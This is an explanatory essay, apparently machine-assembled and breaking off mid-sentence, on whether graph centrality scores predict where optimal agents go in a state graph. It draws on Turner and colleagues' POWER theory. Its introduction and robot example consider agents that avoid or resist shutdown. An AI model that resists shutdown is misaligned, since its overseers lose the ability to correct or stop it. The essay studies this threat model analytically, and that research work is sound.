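# Can graph centrality predict where optimal and trained agents go?

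## States, goals, visits and centrality

A centrality measure gives each node of a network a score for how well placed it is. The idea comes from the study of small groups. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, traces it to Alex Bavelas, who suggested in 1948 that people at central points of a communication network have more influence on what the group does. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an idealised decision-maker. Centrality can be calculated for any network, including one whose nodes are the situations an agent can be in and whose edges are the moves between them. The question here is whether the scores on such a network predict where agents go.

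If graph centrality can predict where agents go, nobody needs to know an agent's goal to make the prediction. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that developers may know the environment in which they deploy a system but not exactly which rewards it will pursue. People worry most about shutdown. If the layout of an environment alone showed that agents with most goals avoid the off switch, one could expect a system to resist shutdown even if nobody had worked out its goal.

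There are reasons to doubt that layout can predict this much. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but suspects that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring. Centrality scores nearly always produce a ranking, but it may not match anything agents do. Experiments with human groups have had mixed results. Freeman quotes a 1968 review which found that they had "not produced consistent and cumulative results".

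### A robot and an off switch

A diagram with four dots can show everything a simple robot can do. Each dot is a state, meaning a full description of the situation, and each arrow is a move that one of the robot's actions brings about. The middle dot is a hall. Two-way arrows join it to a workshop on the left and a storeroom on the right, and a one-way arrow runs from the hall down to a fourth dot, "off". The robot can also wait where it is, and once it is off, it can only wait.

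The drawing is the robot's state graph: a directed graph with one node per state and an edge wherever some action leads from one state to another. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of learning methods that split long tasks into parts, give the usual condition for an edge from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$\sum_a p(s' \mid s,a) > 0,$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in $s$, leads to $s'$. A move that works one time in a hundred therefore gets the same edge as a move that never fails. Any score computed from the bare graph ignores the difference.

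A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Goals are represented as rewards, which are numbers attached to states. The agent collects a state's reward at every step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now. An agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and far-sighted when γ is near 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

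To say where a policy takes the agent, Turner and colleagues use the visit distribution, the discounted count of how often policy π is in each state from a given start $s$:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. If a robot starts in the hall, then goes to the workshop and stays there, its count at γ = 0.9 is 1 for the hall, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 for the workshop, and 0 for the other two states. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The policy's value from that starting state is the sum of each entry multiplied by its state's reward.

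The formula depends on both the start state and γ, so a claim that agents "tend to visit" some state is incomplete unless it specifies both or how to average over them.

### Two models of an unknown goal

In the simpler model, the random destination, one state picked at random has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. The optimal agent takes a shortest route to that state and stays there. Something close to this is common in machine learning. Klissarov and colleagues note that much work on "goal-conditioned" agents, which receive their goal as an input, treats the set of states as the set of goals.

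The other model, the random reward, gives every state its own reward, drawn independently from one distribution, for instance uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent now also collects rewards along the way, so its best route can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the workshop, 0.3 in the hall, 0.9 in the storeroom and 0.4 in the off state, and the robot starts in the workshop. To reach the storeroom, it must pass through the hall, where the reward is lower. The trip gives a higher total discounted reward than staying in the workshop forever only if γ is above one third. With a single destination there is no such threshold, because no state on the way gives any reward and the shortest route is best at every γ between 0 and 1.

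Both models deliberately treat all states alike, so any tendency that appears must come from the layout and not from the goals. This assumption is also their weakness. As Turner and colleagues observe, if all the probability is on one goal, optimal agents do whatever that goal requires, and one can choose the goal so that they go left, right or straight to the off state.

### Passing through, resting, and the value of being there

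A forecast about a state could concern at least three quantities. The first is the passage probability, the chance that a journey visits the state at least once, counting its start and end. The second is the chance that the state is the agent's resting place, where it ends up and stays (in some environments the resting place is a cycle of states). The third is the value of being there, which is how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over goals.

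The robot example shows how much these differ. The robot starts in the workshop and is sent to a random destination among the four states, with γ = 0.9.

| State | Passage probability | Chance of resting there | Average discounted visits | Average optimal value from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop (start) | 1 | 1/4 | 3.25 | 8.80 |
| Hall | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.70 | 9.25 |
| Storeroom | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.03 | 8.80 |
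| Off | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

The off state has by far the lowest value, since a robot that is off can achieve only one goal out of four, but the robot is exactly as likely to end up there as in the hall. Someone who reports that random goals make shutdown no rarer than any other ending may therefore seem to disagree with someone who reports that shutdown destroys most of an agent's prospects, when the first is describing how often agents end in a state and the second how valuable that state is. Much of the argument about whether agents "go to" powerful states comes from the same confusion, and no experiment will settle it until both sides say which measure they mean.

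The most damaging mistake is to treat a state's value as a prediction of whether agents will go there. The hall has the highest value in the table, yet a quarter of the robots never enter it, because they start in the workshop and that is also their destination. A state's value describes what an agent could do from there. Whether going there is worthwhile depends on where the agent starts and what its goal is. Two of the best-known scores for states, POWER and empowerment, measure this kind of value. Turner and colleagues define POWER as a normalised average of optimal value over random rewards. Empowerment measures how much an agent's next few actions can determine what it later observes.

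The visits column also needs careful reading, because it counts both passing through a state and resting there. Three times as many journeys pass through or end in the hall as the storeroom, but the hall has only a third more discounted visits. A journey crosses the hall in one step, whereas an agent that rests in the storeroom adds to the storeroom's count at every later step. As γ approaches 1, steps spent resting dominate the count, and the four states' shares become equal.

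### Four centrality measures

Freeman reduced the measures then in use to three ideas, all of which give the top score to the centre of a star. Degree is the number of edges at a node:

$$C_D(k) = \sum_i a(i,k),$$

with $a(i,k)$ equal to 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $k$ and 0 if not. Closeness is the inverse of the summed shortest distances from a node to all others:

$$C_C(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_i d(k,i)}.$$

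Betweenness adds up, over all pairs of other nodes, the share of shortest paths that run through the node in question:

$$C_B(k) = \sum_{i<j} \frac{g_{ij}(k)}{g_{ij}},$$

where $g_{ij}$ counts the shortest paths between $i$ and $j$, and $g_{ij}(k)$ counts those that pass through $k$.

Eigenvector centrality, the fourth, makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

$$x_k = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i A_{ik}\, x_i,$$

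where $A_{ik}$ is 1 if there is an edge from $i$ to $k$, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of that table of ones and zeros. The textbook chapter *Measures and Metrics* describes how to compute it: give every node a score of 1, replace each score by the sum of its neighbours' scores, and repeat until the proportions settle. A node can score high by having many neighbours or by having a few important ones.

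None of these centralities measures power in the everyday sense. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Centrality and Power* warns students to distinguish centrality from power, and in some bargaining networks the most central person earns less than their neighbours.

State graphs have one-way edges, so one must choose which direction to count. *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) uses incoming edges throughout. *Centrality properties of directed module members in social networks* (2008) uses two scores, in-closeness for distances that end at the node and out-closeness for distances that start there. The choice can reverse a ranking. In the robot's drawing, every other state can reach "off", at distances 1, 2 and 2, so "off" has an in-closeness of 1/5. The other three states score zero because they can't be reached from "off", which puts an infinite distance in each of their sums. By out-closeness,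 "off" scores zero and the hall ranks first with 1/3.

The common fix of leaving unreachable pairs out of the sum makes things worse. In-closeness becomes 1/2 for the hall, 1/3 for each side room and 1/5 for "off", so "off" drops from first to last although the graph is the same. Boldi and Vigna warn that this formula gives higher scores to nodes that few others can reach. They prefer harmonic centrality, which adds up the inverses of the distances and counts the inverse of an infinite distance as zero. With incoming distances, the hall and "off" then tie at 2 and the side rooms each get 1.5.

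The right edge direction depends on which column one wants to forecast. Incoming edges affect how easily agents starting elsewhere reach a state, while outgoing edges affect its value because they are the agent's options. The definition of closeness above therefore follows outgoing edges. A state with a thousand outgoing moves gives the agent a thousand options, so advice from other fields can mislead here. *Measures and Metrics* recommends incoming edges for eigenvector centrality because a web page gets its importance from the pages that link to it, and anyone can make a page with a thousand outgoing links.

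Eigenvector centrality has a further problem when moves can't be undone. The score passes along edges, so a node with no incoming edges gets zero, and so does a node whose only incoming edges come from such nodes. In a graph with no cycles, such as the positions of a board game in which each move permanently adds a piece, every node scores zero. Betweenness is easier to adapt to directed graphs. White and Borgatti (1994), in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*, count ordered pairs, treating A to B and B to A as separate, and then halve the total to match Freeman's scale. The robot's hall lies on four such routes (workshop to storeroom, storeroom to workshop, workshop to "off", and storeroom to "off"), so it scores 2.

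### Scoring a forecast

Borgatti's *Centrality and network flow* (2005) argues that each centrality formula assumes a particular kind of traffic. It treats a node's score as the expected outcome for that node under that kind of flow, and uses simulations to show that the standard formulas give wrong answers for other kinds. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* reduces Borgatti's approach to the questions of how often traffic passes through a node and how long it takes to get there. Neither question is about where traffic stops, so there is no reason to expect a measure built to answer them to predict stopping points.

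Newman, in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, places ordinary betweenness at one end of a range, where whatever moves through the network knows where it is going and takes a shortest path. At the other end, it wanders at random until it reaches its target. An optimal agent with a random destination belongs at the shortest-path end. A trained agent may not, because training need not produce a policy close to optimal, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* notes. A score that works for one kind of agent therefore has to be tested separately on the other.

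Testing a forecast means comparing states' centrality scores with their measured visits. The usual measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the states on the two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Someone who only needs to know which few states to watch can instead count how many states are in the top ten on both lists.

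Either number needs a baseline, and degree is the obvious one. Boldi and Vigna call indegree "a good baseline" that sometimes beats more sophisticated methods. Degree is especially useful for agents because, on a connected graph with two-way edges, a random walker's long-run share of time at each node is proportional to the node's degree. Degree therefore correctly predicts the long-run visits of an agent with no goal, and a more complex measure that does no better has captured nothing about the effect of having goals.

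A line of five nodes, F–E–D–E–F, is small enough to check all this by hand. It has two ends (F), two next-to-end nodes (E) and a middle (D), and the agent can move both ways along every edge. Whether it can also wait in place doesn't affect either of the scores below. Freeman lists this graph as the "chain" and also gives closeness on a relative scale, where 1 means a node is directly connected to every other node.

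| Node | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness | Relative closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (middle) | 2 | 6 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| E (next to end) | 2 | 7 | 1/7 | 0.57 |
| F (end) | 1 | 10 | 1/10 | 0.40 |

D and the two E nodes have the same degree, but D has higher closeness. If, for illustration, an agent visited D most, the two E nodes equally often after that, and the two F nodes least, closeness would have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the visits, and degree would still have 0.91. A paper that reported only the correlation for closeness would seem to give it strong support, even though counting each node's edges predicts the visits nearly as well.

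## Optimal agents sent to random destinations

An optimal agent with a random destination follows a shortest path, and a state's betweenness counts the shortest paths through it. Under a few conditions on how trips are drawn, a state's betweenness therefore equals the traffic through it, up to a constant.

### From shortest paths to visits

Suppose that every state is reachable from every other, that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that every move counts equally. Every ordered pair of different states is equally likely to be the start and destination. As before, only the destination carries a reward, so the agent takes a path with the fewest moves whatever its γ. *A space of goals* (2021) gets the same behaviour from a different reward. There the trip ends at the goal and each step carries a penalty, so the optimal value of a state is the negative of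 its distance to the goal.

Some pairs of states have several shortest paths between them. Assume that the agent then picks one of them at random, each with the same chance. On a trip from $s$ to $t$, the chance that a third state $k$ lies on the chosen path is $g_{st}(k)/g_{st}$, the fraction that appears in the formula for betweenness. A graph with $n$ states has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so averaging over trips gives

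$$\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } k \text{ on the way}] = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{\substack{s \neq t \\ s,t \neq k}} \frac{g_{st}(k)}{g_{st}}.$$

The sum is the betweenness of $k$ over ordered pairs. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so the expected number of visits equals the probability that the trip passes through $k$ between its endpoints. If all edges are two-way, this probability is Freeman's $C_B(k)$, which counts each pair once, divided by $n(n-1)/2$.

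This result follows from algebra, so it holds on every graph that meets the conditions. Running such agents and finding that betweenness predicts their visits perfectly would test only the code.

*Payment-failure times for random Lightning paths* (Abedesselam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) proves the matching result for edges and applies it to payments between random members of the Lightning Network, a payment system built on top of Bitcoin. A channel in this network fails once too much money has flowed through it in one direction. The chance that a payment uses a channel equals the channel's normalised betweenness, so betweenness can be used to predict which channels will fail first. In simulations on a map of the network from April 2025, an average of about 40,000 payments of 0.001 bitcoin went through before the first failure when the total capacity was spread evenly over the channels,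 compared with about 782,000 when it was allocated according to betweenness. The simulated payments were designed to meet the result's conditions, so the gain is not evidence that real payments meet them.

The passage probability also counts the two ends of the trip. Each state is the start of $n-1$ ordered pairs and the destination of another $n-1$, which adds $2/n$:

$$P(k) = \frac{2}{n} + \frac{C_B(k)}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

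Only the second term depends on the layout of the graph. The agent is equally likely to end up at any state $k$, with probability $1/n$, because its destination is drawn uniformly at random. Betweenness can predict which states these agents pass through, but not where they end up.

### The five-node line

The line F–E–D–E–F has ten pairs of nodes, and each node is an endpoint of four of them. D has two nodes on either side, so it also lies between the nodes of 2 × 2 = 4 other pairs. Each E has one node on one side and three on the other, so it lies between the nodes of 1 × 3 = 3 other pairs.

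| Node | Pairs with the node at one end | Pairs with the node in between | Passage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (middle) | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| E (next to end) | 4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| F (end) | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The five probabilities should add up to the average number of nodes on a trip, and they do. Their sum is 0.8 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 3. The ten distances add up to 20, so the average trip has two moves and touches three nodes.

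The previous section assumed the order D, E, F for illustration, so closeness also ranks the nodes correctly. The line is too simple to distinguish betweenness from closeness.

A slightly bigger graph does separate them. In this graph, a hub is connected to five dead ends and to one end of a corridor of three states. The middle state of the corridor has a summed distance of 19 to the other states and each dead end has 18, so closeness ranks the dead ends higher. But the shortest paths for 15 of the 36 pairs of states include the middle of the corridor, and only 8 include any given dead end.

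Anyone who calculates these scores with standard software should check whether it counts the ends of a path. According to its documentation, the betweenness centrality function in NetworkX, a widely used Python library, divides by $n(n-1)/2$ for two-way graphs if the ends count and by $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ if they do not. Without the ends, the line's scores are 0.67 for D, 0.5 for E and 0 for F. Each score is the correct probability that a trip between two other nodes passes through that node, but a reader could easily take the zero to mean that agents never visit F, when 40% of trips start or finish there.

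### Two rooms and a doorway

Another example graph has two rooms of five states each. Every state has an edge to every other state in its room. A single doorway state joins the rooms, with an edge to one state in each. The graph has 11 states and 110 ordered trips.

| State | Degree | Trips that start or end there | Trips that pass through | Passage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 2 | 20 | 50 | 70/110 = 0.64 |
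| The 2 states beside it | 5 | 20 | 48 | 68/110 = 0.62 |
| The 8 other room states | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20/110 = 0.18 |

The 50 trips through the doorway are those from one room to the other, 5 × 5 in each direction. A state beside the doorway is on every trip between the four other states in its room and the six states outside that room, which makes 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 trips. No trip passes through an ordinary room state, because its neighbours in the room are also neighbours of each other.

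Degree is a poor predictor of passage probability here. The doorway has the fewest edges of any state but the most traffic, and the rank correlation between degree and passage probability over the 11 states is 0.19. (A random walker would spend less time in the doorway than in any other state.) Closeness again ranks the states correctly, with summed distances of 18, 19 and 25, but it understates the differences between them. The doorway's closeness is 1.4 times that of an ordinary room state, while its passage probability is 3.5 times as high. This ratio of passage probabilities grows with room size. With $m$ states in each room, the doorway's passage probability is $(m+2)/(2m+1)$ and an ordinary state's is $2/(2m+1)$, so for rooms of 50 states the doorway is on 51% of trips and an ordinary state is on 2%.

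The doorway does not always have the highest betweenness. *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008), which uses betweenness to choose subgoals for learning agents, computed it for a grid of squares in which a doorway joins two rooms. The two squares beside the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway itself. The table suggests why. With equal rooms, a state beside the doorway has only two fewer trips passing through it than the doorway. In a grid, unlike in a fully connected room, some trips that stay inside the room also cross that square, and a few of those are enough to reverse the order. A forecast can therefore be right about the busy region but wrong about the single most visited state.

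### Ties between shortest paths

The way an agent breaks ties between shortest paths can affect how often it visits a node. Suppose that an agent can go from its start to A or B. From A it can continue to C or D, and from B only to E. C, D and E all lead straight to the destination. Two of the three shortest paths go through A, so an agent that chooses evenly among *paths* goes through A with probability 2/3. An agent that chooses evenly among optimal *actions* is equally likely to choose A or B at the start, so it goes through A with probability 1/2.

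Betweenness assumes that the agent chooses A with probability 2/3, favouring it at the start because more paths continue from it. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) works through a fork with three paths and finds that, to make the paths equally likely, the policy must take the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. An agent that knows only which actions are optimal has no reason to favour A.

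*Universal Behavior of Load Distribution in Scale-free Networks* defines a measure, called load, that fits the coin-tossing agent. A packet of data divides evenly at each branching point, and a node's load is the total amount that passes through it. Load depends on the direction of travel. If the fork's edges are two-way and the agent makes the return trip, it chooses among C, D and E, two of which lead to A, so A's share becomes 2/3. Betweenness gives A 2/3 in both directions.

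An agent can choose among optimal actions in other ways and still be just as optimal. If it always takes the first optimal action on its list, it goes through A either every time or never. In *Two betweenness centrality measures based on Randomized Shortest Paths*, Kivimäki, Lebichot and colleagues (2016) start from a traveller that moves partly at random and reduce the randomness towards zero. In the limit, the traveller takes only shortest paths, each weighted by its probability under a random walk on the whole graph. On the two-way fork, this gives A a share of 4/7.

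The effect seen in the fork also occurs in ordinary layouts, such as an open room of 3 × 3 squares. With no diagonal moves, four of the six shortest paths between opposite corners cross the centre. The centre's share is 2/3 if the agent chooses among paths and 1/2 if it chooses among actions.

Over a whole network the differences tend to be small. Kivimäki and colleagues report that the three shortest-path measures they compare rank nodes very similarly in practice. *Universal Model of Urban Street Networks* (2025) tests the effect of ties on a square lattice by randomly changing each street's length by up to 10%, which leaves one shortest route between most places. The Gini coefficient of betweenness, which measures how unequally the scores are spread, moved from 0.7539 to 0.7534. The overall inequality therefore barely changed, though individual junctions could still have swapped ranks.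 Gridworlds, the grids of squares on which researchers often test agents, have many ties, so anyone comparing betweenness with visits there should state which tie rule the agents follow.

### When the start is known

Someone making a forecast about a particular system usually knows where it will start, and then an average over all starts is the wrong quantity. In *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills* (2007), Şimşek and Barto score a state $v$ from a fixed start $s$ by

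$$c_s(v) = \sum_{t \neq v,\, s} \frac{g_{st}(v)}{g_{st}},$$

and point out that adding these scores over all starts gives betweenness. If the other $n-1$ states are equally likely destinations, the chance that the trip touches $v$ is $(1 + c_s(v))/(n-1)$. Where shortest paths are unique, this is simply the share of destinations that are $v$ itself or lie beyond it. Bareinboim and Barbosa (2007), in *Descents and nodal load in scale-free networks*, split up a node's traffic in the same way, by drawing a tree of shortest paths from each start and counting what hangs below the node.

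On the five-node line, an agent that starts at the left end visits the nodes with probabilities 1, 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, from left to right. The two E nodes, second and fourth in the line, have the same betweenness, but the agent is twice as likely to visit the second. The rank correlation between betweenness and these probabilities is 0.11. Nearness to the start, which is not a centrality measure, gives a rank correlation of 0.97.

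Averaging over the five possible starts gives the earlier numbers again. D has a probability of 3/4 from each of the four other nodes and 1 from itself, so its mean is 0.8. Betweenness is therefore suitable for forecasting where many agents go when they start all over the environment, or where one agent goes when it gets a new destination each time it arrives. For an agent switched on once in a known place, the fixed-start score is correct and takes less computation.

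### One-way moves and unequal costs

If some moves are irreversible, some trips are impossible, and the forecast depends on whether those trips are counted. The robot in the previous section has four states and therefore 12 ordered pairs of start and destination. The three trips that start in "off" are impossible. The robot can never earn any reward on them, so every policy is optimal, and there is no shortest path from which to predict its behaviour. If these trips are excluded, all 9 remaining trips touch the hall, 5 touch each side room and 3 touch "off". If they are included, and the robot is counted as staying in "off", the totals out of 12 are 9 for the hall, 5 for each side room and 6 for "off". Including them moves "off" from last place to second, even though the robot behaves the same on the trips it can make.

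Unequal costs are simpler to handle. The agent takes the lowest-cost path instead of the one with the fewest moves, so the same formula works once $g_{st}$ counts lowest-cost paths. Şimşek and Barto (2008) set each edge's length to its expected cost. In one of their examples, a grid has two kinds of square, and leaving one kind costs a hundred times as much as leaving the other. Betweenness peaks at two places that act like doorways despite having no walls, and calculating it on the state graph without costs would miss them. No set of edge costs can represent the random reward, where the agent also chooses which state is worth staying in.

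### Destinations that are not equally likely

Suppose that one knows how often each trip occurs, and write $p_{st}$ for the probability of a trip from $s$ to $t$. The expected number of visits on the way is then

$$\sum_{\substack{s \neq t \\ s,t \neq k}} p_{st}\,\frac{g_{st}(k)}{g_{st}}.$$

Ordinary betweenness is the special case in which all the $p_{st}$ are equal. *Contested logistics* (2025), a study of military transport, sums only over trips from a set of origins (forts) to a set of destinations (ports), so every other pair has a weight of zero. *Routing Betweenness Centrality*, by Dolev, Elovici and Puzis, allows any table of traffic between pairs and any loop-free routing rule, so its measure can also handle an agent that breaks ties in an unusual way.

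The weights can substantially change a state's passage probability. In the two-room example, if trips between rooms become a tenth as frequent as other trips, the doorway's passage probability falls from 0.64 to 25/65, or 0.38, while the probability for an ordinary room state barely changes, from 0.18 to 0.17. If no trips went from one room to the other, agents would visit the doorway only when it was the start or the destination.

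Bockholt and Zweig, in *Process-driven betweenness centrality measures*, used records of human journeys to test the assumptions that journeys follow shortest paths and that all pairs of start and destination are equally likely. The records covered 51,306 routes from a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another, 3,044 solutions of a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and about 64 million journeys by US airline passengers. The shortest-path assumption held fairly well. Air travellers almost always took a shortest route, and the typical Wikipedia or Rush Hour player took only about one extra step. But the journeys were not spread evenly across pairs, since passengers travelled between only 53% of the possible pairs of cities and the Wikipedia players covered 0.14% of the pairs of articles.

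Rush Hour is the most relevant of the three because its network is a state graph, with 364 positions of the blocks and an edge for each legal move. All players start from one position and try to reach any of a few solved ones. Ordinary betweenness had a rank correlation of at most 0.46 with the scores that Bockholt and Zweig derived from the journeys. Betweenness restricted to paths from the start to the solved positions reached 0.97 with the scores that took only the pairs of endpoints from the data and assumed shortest paths between them. It did much worse against counts of the positions players passed through, since players often visited positions that lie on no shortest solution. Weighting the pairs correctly fixes the assumption about goals, but the measure still assumes an optimal agent. On the Wikipedia and airline networks, by contrast, ordinary betweenness correlated strongly with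 all the journey-based scores, even though the pairs were far from equally likely there too.

### Chance in the moves and chance in the network

When moves can fail, the agent has a best action in every state but no fixed path. One can still calculate its expected visits exactly. Fix a destination, find the optimal policy for reaching it, and end the trip on arrival. Let $Q$ be the table of probabilities that this policy takes the agent from one non-destination state to another in one step. The matrix

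$$N = (I - Q)^{-1} = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots$$

then contains the expected visits: $N_{sk}$ is the average number of times that an agent starting in $s$ is in $k$ before it arrives. (*Locating community smells in software development processes using higher-order network centralities* applies the same matrix to recorded paths.) Averaging over starts and destinations gives the quantity that betweenness gives when nothing is left to chance.

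An agent can now be in the same state more than once, so its expected number of visits to a state can exceed the probability that it passes through that state. The probability that it ever reaches $k$ is $N_{sk}/N_{kk}$. If each move on the five-node line fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was, the passage probabilities are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, but the agent stays for an average of 1.25 steps in each state it passes through.

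Chance can also change the best route. Suppose a shortcut works one time in a hundred and a reliable detour takes five moves. The shortcut has length 1 on the bare state graph, so centrality based on shortest paths counts only it, but an agent trying to arrive quickly takes the detour. Giving the shortcut a length of 100, the average number of attempts it needs, fixes this case. That would not be enough if a failed attempt moved the agent to a third state, because the length of the trip would then depend on where the agent landed. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) handles chance moves in general by turning the whole decision problem into a shortest-path problem on a specially built graph.

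In *Betweenness-Central Nodes Under Uncertainty* (May 2026), Bao, Kontou and Vogiatzis study networks that are themselves uncertain. Edges fail and travel times vary, so the most central node changes over time. They imagine an inspection crew stationed at the node that is currently most central. Each period the network changes, and the crew moves to the node with the highest betweenness in the part of the network it can still reach. The process stops if that part becomes too small. A node's score is the share of time the crew spends there before the process stops, which they compute from a matrix of the form $(I-Q)^{-1}$.

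The chain of Bao and colleagues uses the same algebra as the agent with unreliable moves, but it tracks which node is most central, not a traveller with a destination. In their example, three triangles are connected to a central node by spokes of high, middling and low reliability. Ordinary betweenness gives the same score to the three nodes where the spokes attach, while betweenness averaged over many random versions of the network ranks them by the reliability of their spokes. Bao and colleagues' score ranks the node on the least reliable spoke above the node on the middling one. The least reliable spoke is usually broken, so a crew at that end gets stuck in its own triangle and keeps reporting the same node as the local centre. This may be useful to someone with a fixed monitoring post, but it is a poor guide to where travellers go.

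For travellers, the simple average is the better choice, and it is exact if the agent learns which edges are working before it sets off. The betweenness identity then holds for each version of the network in which all trips are possible, so it also holds for the average over those versions. An agent that discovers a broken edge only on reaching it has to plan for that possibility, and its visits must be calculated from the optimal policy and the matrix $N$.

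If the forecaster is unsure only whether the map is accurate, a simpler option is ε-betweenness, listed in *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of node scores. It counts every path at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as long as the shortest, so at ε = 0.25 a five-step path counts equally with a four-step one. An optimal agent with a correct map would never take the longer path, but counting it allows for the forecaster's doubt about which path is really shorter.

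## Optimal agents with a random reward on every state

An agent with a random reward on every state has to choose where to stay as well as how to get there, so betweenness covers only part of the problem. The main theory of such agents is in Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they revised several times between 2019 and 2021. The theory relies on POWER, which averages optimal value over random rewards. They considered using centrality instead but decided against it.

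### How POWER came about

The theory grew out of work on side effects. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proposes rewarding an agent for its task while penalising it for changing its ability to do other tasks. The penalty is meant to keep a robot told to cross a room from, for example, kicking a credit card under the fridge. It requires measuring how well the agent could pursue goals it does not have. Averaging this ability over many goals shows how much the agent can do from a given state. Turner and colleagues call this measure power, following a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

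In an appendix to their June 2020 draft, Turner and colleagues considered degree and closeness as measures of power but rejected both because they measure distance in the graph rather than control over the future.

A simple example supports them. State A leads to ten states, which all lead to the same final state. State B leads through a corridor of two states to three final states. All moves are one-way, and the agent can stay only in final states. A has ten neighbours and B has one, and A is on average much nearer to the states it can reach. But an agent at B can choose the best of three final states, while an agent at A always ends up in the same one.

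POWER is defined from the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward of its starting state whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops the score from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state that leaves the agent no choice has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. In a world of $n$ states, the most POWER a state can have is $n/(n+1)$, the expected highest of $n$ independent rewards. A state reaches that maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

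*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, illustrates the score with a small game. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent whose next state depends only on its current state and action.) At the start, the agent can take candy or wait. After waiting, it can take chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug are final states. A very short-sighted agent compares only candy with waiting, so the POWER of the start is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two rewards. A very far-sighted agent compares the three final states, so the POWER rises to 3/4.

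### Counting reachable states

Degree is closer to POWER than the rejection suggests. Turner and colleagues prove that, as γ approaches 0, the POWER of a state in a deterministic environment is the expected highest reward among the states one move away. If rewards are independent, this depends only on the number of those states. So POWER ranks states exactly by their number of outgoing edges, counting the edge from a state to itself where the agent can wait. Degree can therefore misrank states only for agents that look more than one step ahead.

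At the other extreme, as γ approaches 1, POWER depends only on which resting places the agent can reach. If an agent can get from $s$ to $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$, and strictly more if moving to $s'$ puts some resting place out of reach. If every state can reach every other, no move puts a resting place out of reach, so POWER is the same everywhere in this limit, as Turner proves. For γ below 1, if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

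For values of γ in between, the 2020 draft has an exact formula for a class of states that it calls time-uniform. A state is time-uniform if, after any number of steps, all the states that the agent could be in offer the same next moves, or else all of them are final. The agent can then take the best reward at each step without giving up anything later, and

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{highest of } |\text{REACH}(s,t)| \text{ rewards}\right],$$

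where REACH$(s,t)$ is the set of states that the agent can be in after exactly $t$ steps. Turner gives an example in which the agent chooses between two states, then among three, and then has to go to a single final state. With uniform rewards, the terms are 2/3, 3/4 and then 1/2 forever. At γ = 0.5 this gives a POWER of 0.65. As γ approaches 1 it falls to 1/2, because the early choices become a negligible part of the agent's future.

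The same counts of reachable states also determine closeness. If the agent can wait in every state, REACH$(s,t)$ contains every state within $t$ moves of $s$, and the sum of distances from $s$ in a connected graph of $n$ states is

$$\sum_i d(s,i) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(n - |\text{REACH}(s,t)|\big).$$

From the middle of the five-node line, for instance, the agent can reach 1, 3 and 5 states after 0, 1 and 2 steps. That leaves 4, 2 and 0 states out of reach, which sum to 6. Closeness weights every unreached state equally at every step, whereas the draft's formula discounts later steps and gives less credit for each extra option. With uniform rewards, a third option raises the expected best reward by 0.083, but an eleventh raises it by only 0.008.

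Most states are not time-uniform, and for them the formula gives only an upper bound. An agent that takes the best reward now may be moving away from a better one.

Distance also enters POWER directly. If the agent has to pass through a corridor of $\ell$ forced moves before it has any choice, Turner and colleagues show that the POWER at the entrance is

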